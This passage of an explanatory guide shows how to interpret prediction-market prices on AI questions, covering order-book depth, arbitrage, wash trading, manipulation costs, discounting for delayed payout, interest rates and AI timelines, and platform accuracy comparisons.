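| 25 cents | 4,000 | $1,000 | $1,880 |
| 30 cents | 4,000 | $1,200 | $3,080 |
| 35 cents | 8,000 | $2,800 | $5,880 |
| 40 cents | 12,000 | $4,800 | $10,680 |

Someone with $1,000 buys all the shares offered at 21 and 23 cents for $880 and spends the remaining $120 on 480 shares at 25 cents, for a total of 4,480 shares at an average of 22.3 cents. Someone with $10,000 gets 30,300 shares at an average of 33 cents, almost twice the displayed 18 percent. The same calculation on the bids gives the average price for a seller.

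Depth also affects how much effort informed people put into a contract. In this example, a trader who has good reason to think the chance is 25 percent can buy 4,000 shares for $880 before the next offer reaches 25 cents. At that estimate the shares are worth $1,000, so the expected profit is $120, or about $85 after Polymarket's fees. Few people would spend a week studying Anthropic's accounts for that. If the average price of a $10,000 order is close to the ask, an informed trader can expect to earn much more, and the quote is more trustworthy.

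Calculating the average price is necessary because the best price usually covers only a small part of the shares on offer. In Dubach's sample, the best bid and ask held a median of 14 percent of the shares available at the ten best prices on each side, and the rest were spread fairly evenly across the other nine prices. In 9 percent of the contracts, more than half of the shares were at the best price, so a small order would trade at the quote but a larger one would soon get much worse prices.

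### How much arbitrage the order books allowed

Two studies from 2026 used order books to find out how much money traders could have made from inconsistent prices on Polymarket.

The basketball study, *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, covered 4 February to 4 March 2026. A program recorded the best bid and ask for each contract every four or five seconds, and the researchers counted an opportunity only if a trader could have invested at least $10. Across 3,042 contracts, they found seven occasions during play when buying both sides of a single contract, or creating and selling both, would have guaranteed a profit. These lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, about as long as the interval between recordings.

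The study's second test compared contracts on a team winning by more than a stated margin with contracts on the same team winning at all. A team that wins by more than the margin has also won, so the first contract shouldn't cost more than the second. The researchers found 290 occasions when it did. These lasted a median of 16 seconds and offered a median return of 1 percent. In 77 percent of them, a trader couldn't invest even $100 and could buy about 15 pairs of shares on average. A trader who put up to $100 into every opportunity would have made $560 in the month. Buying everything available at the best prices would have made about $2,000.

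The researchers also discarded 233 apparent opportunities of this second kind because they came from outdated offers left in the order book after the game had ended but before the contracts had paid. The same thing can happen with an AI contract, for example when a company has announced a model but the platform has not yet settled the release contract. A quote from that period is almost useless as a probability.

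Professionals use software to monitor basketball closely, so these figures may make AI contracts look more efficient than they are. Depth may still be comparable, since the average contract on a winning margin drew about $53,000 in trades, close to Asterisk's median of $42,000 for potentially useful contracts.

Of the 624 episodes of mispricing that Gebele and colleagues examined in the hours they sampled, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, nearly the whole of a sampled hour. The others were mostly much shorter, with a median of about 16 seconds. Probably nobody found the long-lasting ones worth trading on.

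The $1.12 million in profits that Gebele and colleagues traced came from 32,702 questions, an average of about $34 each. Traders using Polymarket's instant exchange of NO shares made a median profit per exchange of about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents from late 2024 through 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. The researchers excluded 75 exchanges in December 2025 that appeared to earn three accounts $382,000 in seven minutes, because they suspected transfers between cooperating accounts. Including them would have raised the total by a third.

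Arbitrage on this scale can keep a price consistent for someone trading a few dollars, but it doesn't ensure that someone trading $10,000 can get the quoted price. It is even less likely to do so between platforms, where no instant exchange exists.

### Why volume is a poor guide

Polymarket's FAQ on the Anthropic contract says the contract's $319,400 of trading helps ensure that "a deep pool of market participants" informs the odds. But volume counts past trades, not the offers available now.

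Volume also counts every trade since a contract opened, so it never falls. The Anthropic contract had been open for 77 days, so its volume averaged about $4,100 a day, or roughly $500 a day for each of its eight outcomes. A contract can also have high volume when it is hard to trade near the quoted price. In the basketball study, total volume was highest once a game was over, but the median spread was then about 75 percent of the price, compared with 4 percent before the game, because professional traders had withdrawn their offers.

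A question's total volume also doesn't show how much people traded each outcome. In the Anthropic contract, the $1.75–2.00 trillion outcome accounted for 40 percent of the volume, nearly twice the leading outcome's share, yet it had a wider spread. People had traded $10,447 on Anthropic not going public by the end of 2027, so the other $309,000 is irrelevant to someone interested in that outcome.

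Volume gives some indication of order-book depth. In Dubach's data, contracts with more trading had deeper order books, even after allowing for price, subject and how long they had been open. But ten times the volume was associated with only about two and a half times the depth.

Some of the volume may come from wash trades, in which the same person or a group of cooperating accounts is on both sides. These trades raise the recorded volume, but nobody takes a position. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, searched every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025 for this pattern. Their method looks for accounts that trade mostly with each other, as wash traders do. Rapid buying and selling isn't enough evidence, because honest professional traders do that too.

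One method for detecting wash trades gives each account a score for how consistently it closes its positions before the event is decided. It then repeatedly adjusts each score towards the scores of the accounts on the other side of its trades, until the scores stabilize. An honest professional who trades with the general public ends up with a low score, while accounts that trade only among themselves keep high ones. Trades between two high-scoring accounts count as likely wash trades.

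By this measure, nearly 25 percent of Polymarket's all-time volume was probably wash trading. The share peaked at almost 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by May 2025 and was back at about 20 percent in early October 2025. By subject, the share was 45 percent for sports, 17 percent for elections, 12 percent for other politics and 3 percent for cryptocurrency. For election contracts, it reached 95 percent in one week of March 2025. Because the share varies so much by subject and date, the average is a poor guide to any particular AI contract.

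Sirolly and colleagues can't prove that any given trade was a wash trade, and they present their figures as estimates. Dubach used a much narrower test, which counts only accounts that trade with themselves and pairs of accounts that promptly reverse a trade. Dubach found a median of 1 percent wash trading per contract and a maximum of 22 percent, and calls this a lower bound. A group using many accounts would easily evade this test, so the network method used by Sirolly and colleagues is probably closer to the truth.

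Traders were likely motivated by a digital token that they expected Polymarket to issue, with more going to busier accounts. Trading was free at the time, and Polymarket did not check identities. Fees have since made wash trading more expensive, though not everywhere. At a price of 1 cent, the fee for a million shares in a technology contract is about $500, and the trade adds $1 million to volume counted by face value.

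Yash Kanoria, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. So a contract with heavy wash trading can have an accurate price, but its volume isn't evidence of that. The depth near the quoted price and the time of the last few trades are better evidence.

### What it costs to move a price

Someone who wants a contract to show a higher probability can push its price up by buying it. A company might do this to make its model look like the favourite, or a campaign group might do it to make a law look inevitable. It is hard to know whether a contract has such a buyer, but readers can estimate how much it would cost to move the price.

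Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, used 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much net buying accompanied a price move of a given size. They based the estimate for each kind of share on how far its price typically moved per dollar of net buying. The median was $21,773 for a 5-point move and $43,547 for a 10-point move. For technology contracts, the category in which Polymarket puts most AI questions, it was $8,144 for 5 points, so about $16,000 for 10.

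These figures describe contracts with at least 1,000 trades, and Ibrahim and Zaki could measure an effect in only 43 percent of them. Many AI contracts trade less than that, and their prices are probably cheaper to move. A contract's order book gives a more direct estimate of that cost. In the made-up example above, spending $1,880 would buy every share offered below 30 cents. The spread would then be 15 cents, so Polymarket would display the last trade price, and the chance would appear to have risen from 18 to 25 percent. That price might not last, because other traders could post new offers.

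A manipulator can expect to lose only part of the money spent. Suppose $16,000 of purchases push a price steadily from 18 to 28 cents when the correct probability is 18 percent. The average share costs a little under 23 cents and is worth 18, so the expected loss is about $3,300, or a fifth of the money spent. That is a modest sum for a company with a commercial interest in the odds.

Moving a price is of little use if nobody notices. Ibrahim and Zaki matched Polymarket prices to news articles and found that journalists quoted the odds within a week of a sharp move only 1.4 percent of the time. Journalists quoted contracts that were already prominent much more often, but those contracts cost much more to move. The typical cost of a 5-point move divided by the chance of a quotation was between $0.7 million and $1 million for both obscure and prominent contracts. This is reassuring about news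 coverage, but an official who looks up a thin contract directly will see the manipulated price even if no journalist quotes it.

To test how long a manipulated price lasts, Rasooly and Rozzi (*How manipulable are prediction markets?*, 2025) placed bets on Manifold, the play-money platform, between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 contracts, many of them about AI, to three groups. In one group they bought YES until each price had risen 5 points, in another they bought NO until each price had fallen 5 points, and they left the third alone. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups must come from the bets or from chance.

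The bets opened a 10-point gap between the group whose prices were raised and the group whose prices were lowered. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Averaging a price over a month, a common way to remove noise, would therefore have removed only a small part of the distortion.

Prices recovered faster on contracts with more traders. After a week, contracts with an above-average number had recovered 33 percent of the move, and the others 17 percent. Contracts on questions that Metaculus also covered had recovered 47 percent, against 23 percent for the rest, though that difference could be due to chance. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, prices recover more slowly when traders have no other source of information, because traders treat the price as evidence. A false price then changes their own estimates, and they see nothing to correct.

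The usual reply is that manipulation makes a market more accurate. When a manipulator pushes a price too high, anyone who knows better can profit by betting against it, and the prospect of such profits gives people a reason to become informed. Ibrahim and Zaki cite theory and laboratory work to support this. There is also some field evidence from a racetrack betting experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, in which the effect of large random bets seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes, although Camerer cancelled the bets before the races.

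Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment is a weak test of this reply. They excluded contracts that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points, so traders could earn almost nothing by correcting the prices. They then repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold contracts that used a currency convertible into dollars, spending an average of $15.72 per contract to move prices by 4 points. Prices again recovered substantially within a week, but the raised group stayed above the lowered one throughout. These stakes were small too, and nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with thousands of dollars on a large platform.

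Traders seem likely to correct a wrong price in a busy contract that pays soon. They have much less reason to do so in a thin AI contract that pays in a year, because correcting a 10-point error may earn them only a few hundred dollars and they have to wait for it. A 5-point price move is also harder to spot than a large one because it rarely looks absurd.

Traders can also manipulate a contract's outcome instead of its price. In *settlement manipulation*, they trade the underlying asset just before the deadline so that the contract pays. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) documents this in short-term contracts on cryptocurrency prices. A leaderboard that depends on users' votes could in principle be vulnerable in a similar way.

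You can work out from a contract's order book how much it would cost to move the price 10 points, along with the average prices. If the cost is a few thousand dollars, a sudden jump on only one platform, with no news to explain it, is weak evidence until the other platform follows. But the jump could also come from someone with inside information, in which case ignoring it would be a mistake. A 10-point gap that has built up gradually between two platforms with deep order books is unlikely to be caused by a manipulator, who would have to buy from everyone who disagreed to keep it open.

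## Correcting a price for locked-up money and the value of a dollar

Even a contract with clear rules and a deep order book does not trade at exactly its probability, because buyers pay now for a dollar that arrives later. In 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months a NO share cost about 96 cents. Few traders can have believed the chance was 4 percent. A NO buyer stood to make about 4.2 percent, roughly what US government bonds paid, but had to leave the money on the platform for most of the year.

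Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, use this contract to introduce a correction:

price = probability × D,

where D, the discount, is what a dollar payable at settlement is worth today. It allows for what the money could earn elsewhere, the inconvenience of not having it, and a small risk that the platform fails to pay. D depends on when winners can collect, which may be well after everyone knows the result. On the eve of the 2024 American election, as Lake (2024) reported in *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts*, the platform warned that winners might have to wait until the inauguration, eleven weeks later. At 4 percent a year, that wait takes about 0.8 cents off a certain dollar.

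### Measuring the discount

A price of 96 cents can mean a 96 percent chance with no discount, or a certain outcome with a 4 percent discount. To separate the two, Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts whose outcome was almost certain. They took Polymarket contracts listed up to the end of 2025 that ran for at least two weeks, and kept those in which YES or NO stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They dropped contracts whose price later reversed sharply, and set aside questions with several outcomes, where traders can exchange some NO shares for cash.

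They then took the highest prices in the sample for each length of wait. The contracts at those prices presumably had the least doubt left, so most of the gap between their prices and $1 should be the cost of waiting. They drew the curve in three ways, because a single highest price might be a stale quote.

| Price used to estimate D | Average yearly return | Share of the horizon effect removed |
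|---|---|---|
| The highest | 3.06% | 47.8% |
| The one that 0.1 percent of prices exceed | 4.36% | 60.2% |
| The one that 0.5 percent of prices exceed | 6.89% | 87.6% |

The horizon effect is the tendency of near-certain contracts to cost less than they eventually pay, with a shortfall that grows with the wait. In 154,298 daily prices from 4,273 contracts, the shortfall grew by about 1.7 cents for every 100 days. Dividing each price by D removed between 48 and 88 percent of that growth. A curve can look good just because it was fitted to the prices it corrects, so Gebele and Matthes also split the events into five groups and corrected each group with a curve estimated from the other four. This removed 56 to 93 percent of the growth.

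These figures may overstate the discount. They count any remaining doubt about the outcome of the highest-priced contracts as part of the discount, which makes the required returns too high, as Gebele and Matthes acknowledge. Dropping the contracts that reversed also removes near-certain bets that lost, so the remaining ones look more underpriced than anyone could have known at the time. Longer contracts have more time to reverse, so part of the horizon effect may come from this selection. A yearly return of 3 to 7 percent is a reasonable assumption for a long contract, but the right figure for any particular contract may differ.

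The required return also varies with the wait. It falls steeply as the wait lengthens to about 20 days, and is higher again at around eight months. In the last hours before payment it looks absurdly high. One account made $23,616 from 34,994 trades in contracts whose outcome was already clear, typically holding the shares for about an hour. Its median annualised return was 532 percent, but its median profit per trade was only 4 cents. The discount is small enough to ignore in a contract that pays within days.

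The correction does little to improve prices that are far from certainty. Among prices recorded more than 180 days before settlement, it improved the Brier score only from 0.1070 to 0.1063. Those prices are inaccurate mainly because the future is hard to predict.

### What one price reveals

The formula can't hold for both YES and NO, because traders can swap one share of each for $1 without waiting for settlement, as Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* confirms. Suppose an event five years away has a 50 percent chance and traders want a return of 4 percent a year, so D is 0.82. If both shares sold at their discounted value of 41 cents, anyone could buy the pair for 82 cents and immediately exchange it for $1.

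The two prices therefore add up to about $1, so a discount on one raises the other by about the same amount. In the contract on Christ's return, NO was underpriced at 96 cents, so YES was overpriced at 4 cents. Gebele and Matthes point out that this makes long shots mechanically overpriced.

The cost of waiting that allows two platforms' prices to differ also allows a single price to differ from what people believe. Take a trader who puts the chance at q and intends to hold until payment. A YES share is worth q × D to this trader and costs y, so buying it makes sense only if

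q > y / D.

A NO share is worth (1 − q) × D and costs 1 − y, so buying it makes sense only if

q < 1 − (1 − y) / D.

Anyone whose belief lies between these limits gains nothing by trading. With D at 0.96, a YES price of 4 cents is consistent with any belief from 0 to 4.2 percent. The table shows the range for other prices if traders want a 4 percent annual return.

| YES price | Pays in 1 year | Pays in 3 years | Pays in 5 years |
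|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 1–5% | 0–6% | 0–6% |
| 15 cents | 12–16% | 4–17% | 0–18% |
| 50 cents | 48–52% | 44–56% | 39–61% |
| 90 cents | 90–94% | 89–100% | 88–100% |

The range of probabilities that fit a price is 1/D − 1 wide, whatever the price, unless it is cut off at 0 or 100 percent. If traders want a return of 4 percent a year, the range is 4 points wide for one year and 22 points for five. If they want 7 percent, the five-year range is 40 points wide, and a price of 50 cents fits any probability from 30 to 70 percent.

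A low price is near the top of the range of probabilities consistent with it, and a high price is near the bottom. A low price on a distant event is therefore mainly useful as an upper limit. For example, an event with a 1 percent chance of happening in the next five years could trade at 18 cents, and someone who knew the true chance would still expect to earn less than 4 percent a year by buying NO. The price reaches 18 cents only if somebody is willing to pay that much for YES, but it can then stay at that level.

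This also limits who trades. Creating a new pair of shares requires one buyer for YES and one for NO. If both plan to hold to the end, their beliefs must differ by more than the width of the range. In a five-year contract at 50 cents, the YES buyer must put the chance above 61 percent and the NO buyer must put it below 39 percent. People with moderate views keep their money elsewhere. Gebele and Matthes credit Lionel Page and Robert Clemen with discussing such no-trade regions in 2013, using prices from Intrade. Traders who expect to sell early can still trade inside the range, but they are betting on the future price, which is only partly a bet on the event.

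The bid-ask spread widens the range further, because the upper limit should use the ask and the lower limit the bid. With a bid of 15 cents, an ask of 21 cents, payment in a year and a 4 percent interest rate, the range runs from 12 to 22 percent.

The upper limit is slightly lower if YES can pay before the deadline. For a three-year contract at 15 cents, if winning YES holders wait eighteen months on average, the upper limit falls from 16.9 to 15.9 percent and the lower limit stays at 4.4 percent.

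Questions with several outcomes need much less correction on Polymarket, because traders can exchange NO shares instantly. In a question with eight outcomes, a trader who holds one NO share on each of the seven that have almost no chance can swap them for $6 in cash and one YES share in the eighth. Only about one dollar in seven has to wait for settlement. If D is 0.96, the seven NO shares should cost about 99.4 cents each instead of 96. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in such questions did trade closer to $1, and generally closer still when the question had more outcomes. A 3 percent price for an unlikely company in a leaderboard contract is therefore harder to explain by the wait for settlement than a 3 percent price in a separate YES-or-NO contract with the same deadline.

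### Interest on positions

A platform can narrow the range by paying interest on the money it holds. Kalshi pays 3.50 percent a year on cash and open positions, down from the 4.05 percent it announced when it introduced the scheme. The rate can change at any time. Only users in the United States and its territories qualify, and they must keep an average of at least $250 in the account.

Kalshi's interest nearly removes this problem for a trader who wants 4 percent a year. Five years before payment, that trader would stay out of a 50-cent contract only if they put the probability between 49 and 51 percent, compared with 39 to 61 percent without interest. The interest helps less if the trader has better uses for the money. Someone who wants 10 percent a year would stay out with any belief from 19 to 81 percent if the contract paid no interest. With interest, and a price that stays at 50 cents,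 the range is 29 to 71 percent.

Polymarket pays a 4.00 percent yearly reward, but only on selected contracts. Its documentation lists thirteen eligible events, including the 2028 presidential election, the 2026 midterms, the departure of several national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine. None is about AI. Polymarket can change the rate, and probably the list too, so it is worth checking whether the list now includes a long-running AI contract.

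The reward applies to the current value of YES and NO shares alike, so a trader can hold one of each and earn 4 percent without taking any risk on the event. Gebele and Matthes suspect that this could widen the discount on unrewarded contracts, because traders who can earn 4 percent safely may demand a higher return before they put money into those contracts. They don't yet see this clearly in the data.

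Gebele and Matthes's chart of the highest prices on each platform fits the idea that interest matters. Near-certain contracts stayed closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, and their prices depended less on the time until payout. The two platforms also differ in customers, fees, subjects and settlement, so the chart can't show that interest is the cause. Gebele and Matthes cite better evidence from a simulated market, in which the economist Caleb Maresca found that paying interest on open positions removed about 83 percent of the price distortion in long-horizon contracts.

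The difference in interest tends to make long shots cost more on Polymarket than on Kalshi. Suppose everybody is sure that something won't happen within a year and wants a 4 percent return on their money. YES can stay as high as 3.8 cents on Polymarket without a reward, but only about half a cent on Kalshi. So when a long shot costs 3 cents more on Polymarket, traders on both platforms may hold the same beliefs, in which case the Kalshi price is the better estimate. This reasoning doesn't explain a long shot that costs more on Kalshi.

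### When the event changes what a dollar is worth

Some events also affect how much the winner will value the dollar. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from the standard finance result that an asset's price is the average, over all possible futures, of its payment multiplied by the value of money in that future. Money is worth less to people who have plenty of it, so a payment that arrives when everyone is rich has a lower price today.

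For an event contract, let p be the probability of the event, and let k be the value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. Because YES and NO together cost $1, the YES price is

y = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p).

If an event has a 30 percent probability and a dollar is worth half as much when the event happens, the price is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18 cents. In odds, 30 percent is 3 to 7, and halving the value of a winning dollar makes it 3 to 14. To get from the price back to the probability, you divide the price's odds by k, which is 0.5 here. The table does this for two prices.

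| Value of a dollar if the event happens | Probability behind a 15-cent price | Probability behind a 50-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 64% | 91% |
| Half | 26% | 67% |
| The same | 15% | 50% |
| Double | 8% | 33% |

Wolfers and Zitzewitz model traders with logarithmic utility, which makes a dollar worth half as much to someone who has become twice as rich. If AI raised economic growth from 2 to 30 percent a year, then in just under three years average income would be twice what it would have been at 2 percent growth. So k could conceivably be one half for a contract on explosive growth that pays out some years into the boom.

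The correction can also go the other way. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI would value a dollar more if that happened, so they might buy YES on a contract about mass unemployment as insurance, even at a price above the true probability. A reader therefore has to decide whether a contract's traders expect to be richer or poorer if the event happens before correcting its price. Nobody seems to have measured this for any prediction market.

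For most AI contracts, k is close to 1 and you can skip the correction. Whether Google or Anthropic leads a ranking in December barely affects what traders can buy with a dollar. A law or a stock-market debut makes some people richer or poorer, but few of them set the contract's price.

### Contracts that cannot pay

If the event is human extinction, k is zero because nobody will be there to collect on YES, so the price is zero for any probability below 100 percent. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* (2024) makes the general point that a market can't reward correct forecasts of an outcome that prevents the payout. Points on Manifold and a reputation on Metaculus would be just as worthless, although a forecaster who has staked no money loses nothing by giving an honest estimate.

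An extinction contract may nevertheless show a positive price. If it has five years to run and traders want 4 percent a year, a NO share that is certain to pay every surviving holder is worth only 82 cents today. YES can therefore be priced as high as 18 cents without attracting a buyer for NO, so a price of 2 cents or 15 cents is not useful evidence about the risk.

The problem also affects contracts that don't mention extinction. Andrews and Farboodi show that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value. YES and NO in the same contract are two such assets. Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving by some date, and in a third of those cases it kills everyone before the contract pays. YES then pays in 20 percent of all futures and NO in 70 percent, so the price of YES settles at 20/90, or about 22 cents.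 This is the probability of AGI given that people survive to be paid. To recover the 30 percent, a reader needs a separate estimate of extinction risk, because the price contains no information about it.

A trader who sees a 10 percent chance that humanity will die out before the deadline values both YES and NO a tenth less, on top of the ordinary discount for waiting. For a five-year contract discounted at 4 percent a year, this widens the range of beliefs that fit the price from 22 points to 35. So the people most worried about extinction from AI are among those with the least reason to hold a long contract on it.

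### What interest rates say about AI timelines

Government bonds might seem to avoid this difficulty. A bond buyer gives up money today for money later, so futures in which money is worthless should make bonds cheaper and raise the interest rate they pay. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) built an argument on this, using the formula

r = ρ + σ × g.

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how strongly people prefer money now, which includes the chance that they won't live to spend it later, and σ measures how much they dislike being poor in some years and rich in others. People have little reason to save if AI is about to make everyone rich or kill everyone, so lenders become scarce and rates should rise. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise the real rate from 3 to 31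 percent.

The real interest rate on 30-year American bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues estimated what the rate would have been if investors had believed the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, smoothed to a 2 percent yearly chance of transformative AI until 2030, 3 percent until 2036 and 4 percent until 2052. They assumed a 15 percent chance that such AI would cause extinction and 30 percent annual growth otherwise. Their model gave a rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent without transformative AI. Raising the chance of extinction from 0 to 100 percent increased the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or the bond market was badly wrong and investors who recognized this could profit by betting that rates would rise.

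As Chow and colleagues discuss, that bet pays only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. If AI transforms the world overnight, the bond market won't have time to correct. An investor who expects this can still spend more now, but one person's spending is far too small to move interest rates. Rates therefore depend on what a very large number of savers believe, and may not reflect the beliefs of a few well-informed ones.

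It is also unclear whether expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, so faster growth doesn't automatically lead people to save less. Uncertainty about the future can make people save more, which lowers rates. The gains may also go mostly to those who own shares in AI companies, while other households expect to fall behind and buy safe bonds. Chow and colleagues anticipated this last objection. They argued that investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth, so the desire of the newly rich to spend early would dominate, and that growth of 30 percent a year could hardly happen without benefiting almost everyone.

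Predictions of how AI will affect interest rates depend heavily on the model. Maresca (2025) modeled households competing to build up wealth before AI arrives and found that this could push interest rates up well in advance. In a later Maresca paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households differ in wealth, and the safe interest rate instead falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent.

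The data don't favour the original argument. Andrews and Farboodi looked at American bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. Chow and colleagues' formula suggests that good news about AI progress should have raised yields. Under a simple version of the standard model, the falls imply that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi leave room for other explanations. The releases may instead have moved wealth towards people who save a lot, or improved the government's finances and made its bonds safer.

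*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell after companies released models whose weights they kept private, and rose after releases of models that anyone could download.

Investors therefore seem to react to AI news, but economists don't agree on which way that reaction should move interest rates. Ordinary long-term rates don't confirm that a price of 15 cents for an AGI contract is justified. High rates wouldn't show that the price was too low either, since rates respond to inflation, government borrowing and much else, while the contract pays on a specified event.

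## Judging which platform's price deserves more weight

Two prices can pass all the earlier checks and still differ. For example, one platform might show 40 percent and the other 48, even though the rules match, people can trade at both quotes, and payment is only weeks away. The platforms' track records don't clearly show which price to favour, because two comparisons from the 2024 American election rank the platforms in opposite orders.

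### Opposite results from one election

Clinton and Huang calculated the share of political contracts active on each platform on the eve of the election that had "correctly predicted outcomes better than chance". In effect, a contract counted as right if it was priced above 50 cents and the event happened, or below 50 cents and the event didn't. The share was 93 percent on PredictIt, 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket.

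Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared forecasts of the same races on the same days. They computed the Brier score of each day's probability of a Republican win against the certified result, then averaged the daily scores from 7 October to 5 November 2024. Besides the American platforms, they scored Betfair, about two dozen British bookmakers and three forecasting models built on polls. The table gives the average scores, where lower is better.

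| Contests | Polymarket | Kalshi | PredictIt | Best poll-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National race | 0.166 | 0.185 | 0.219 | 0.241 |
| 7 battleground states | 0.167 | 0.182 | – | 0.213 |
| All 56 state and district contests | 0.040 | 0.041 | – | 0.046 |
| 19 Senate races | 0.090 | 0.090 | – | 0.094 |
| 9 governor races | 0.108 | 0.100 | – | – |

Polymarket has the best score in the national race and the battleground states, although it came last in Clinton and Huang's count. PredictIt, which came first in that count, scored worst of the five markets in the national race and slightly worse than Kalshi in the two battleground states and two Senate races that PredictIt covered.

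### How the measure changes the order

The two studies measure different things, and a small example shows how much that can matter. Suppose two platforms price the same four events.

| Event | Result | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model released by June | Happened | 55% | 90% |
| Company goes public this year | Happened | 55% | 45% |
| Law passes this year | Didn't happen | 45% | 10% |
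| Named model leads in December | Didn't happen | 45% | 10% |

Platform A was on the right side of 50 percent every time, so it scores 100 percent on Clinton and Huang's measure, while B scores 75 percent. But B has the better Brier score, 0.08 against A's 0.20, because it was nearly certain three times and right each time. B's prices are also more useful, since a company that prepares for any law with at least a 20 percent chance would have prepared needlessly if it had relied on A.

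A platform's score on Clinton and Huang's measure also depends on its mix of contracts. Even a platform with perfectly calibrated prices should score below 100 percent, because contracts at 70 cents should fail three times in ten. Its expected score is the average, over all its contracts, of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, where p is the contract's price in dollars. That average is 95 percent if every contract stands at 5 or 95 cents, but 67 percent if every contract stands at 33 or 67 cents. A platform with well-calibrated prices can therefore score badly because it lists uncertain questions.

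*The perils of election prediction markets* (Good Authority, 2025), by a Vanderbilt University colleague of Clinton and Huang, reports that the least accurate contracts in their data were niche ones, such as those on a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many of these. Once Clinton and Huang adjusted for contract type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, though PredictIt stayed ahead. Nechepurenko uses the unadjusted ranking to argue that the most visible platform was the least accurate, but the adjusted comparison gives that argument much less support.

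In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Jack Such, Kalshi's head of media relations, said the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets" and that the right test is calibration, on which he called Kalshi "almost perfectly accurate". Such has a point about the 78 percent, but calibration can't rank platforms by itself either, because it doesn't measure how well they tell likely events from unlikely ones.

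Clinton replied that the paper's main finding, rather than accuracy, was that platforms priced the same presidential contract differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. This suggests that traders were reacting to each other more than to political news. The finding doesn't depend on how anyone scores accuracy, and it is the stronger part of the study.

### One election is very little evidence

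Crane and Strumpf's method better suits someone who needs a probability, but their ranking is weaker than the table suggests. Trump won, so each platform's national score was the squared distance between its price and 100 percent, and whichever platform priced Trump highest was bound to rank first. Polymarket's price averaged 59.5 percent over the month, Kalshi's about 57 and PredictIt's about 53. If Harris had won, the same prices would have reversed the ranking, with scores of roughly 0.28 for PredictIt, 0.33 for Kalshi and 0.35 for Polymarket. The poll-based models, at near 50 percent, would have beaten all three.

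Trump also won all seven battleground states, so Polymarket's lead in those states probably has the same cause. Each party won some of the Senate races, and Kalshi and Polymarket tied across them. Kalshi was ahead in the governors' races and, by 0.223 to 0.229, in the sixteen House districts that both platforms listed.

Crane and Strumpf also tested whether a trader could profit by trusting Polymarket's price over Kalshi's. Each day, the hypothetical trader bought one Kalshi contract on the side that Polymarket favoured. This earned 73 cents per dollar on the national race, but anyone who buys at 58 cents and collects a dollar earns about that much, so the test counts one successful bet thirty times. In the governors' races, the opposite strategy of siding with Kalshi's prices against Polymarket's earned 23 cents per dollar.

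A short calculation shows how many contracts a fair comparison would need. Suppose one platform always shows the true probability and the other is always off by d. The second platform's Brier score is then worse by d² on average. On a single contract with a price near 50 percent, luck moves the difference between the two scores by about d in either direction. Over n independent contracts the luck averages out to about d/√n, so the real difference is twice as large as the luck only when

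n > 4 / d².

Telling which platform is more accurate takes about 625 contracts if their prices are 8 points apart. It takes more than 4,400 if they are 3 points apart, and somewhat fewer if the prices are far from 50 percent. The 2024 contests were not independent, because the same polling error affected many states at once. Finding out whether Kalshi or Polymarket is better on AI would take at least several hundred matched AI contracts, and only those with clearly different prices would help much.

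### Who sets the price

Another way to choose between prices is to look at who trades on each platform. Before the 2024 election, critics argued that prices favoured Trump because the traders were young men who liked cryptocurrency. Crane and Strumpf tested a version of this claim with anonymized records from Kalshi. Kalshi's election traders were 86 percent male, and half were under 30. But people who had made only one trade put 73 percent of their money on Harris. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

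According to the marginal-trader hypothesis, a small group of active, unsentimental traders sets the price, and everyone else's opinions hardly matter. This can happen only if those traders can invest enough to move the price. PredictIt allowed each trader at most $850 per contract, and in its 2016 presidential market registered Democrats placed 36 percent of their shares on Trump, while registered Republicans placed 58 percent. Crane and Strumpf think the limit kept profit-seeking traders from setting the price.

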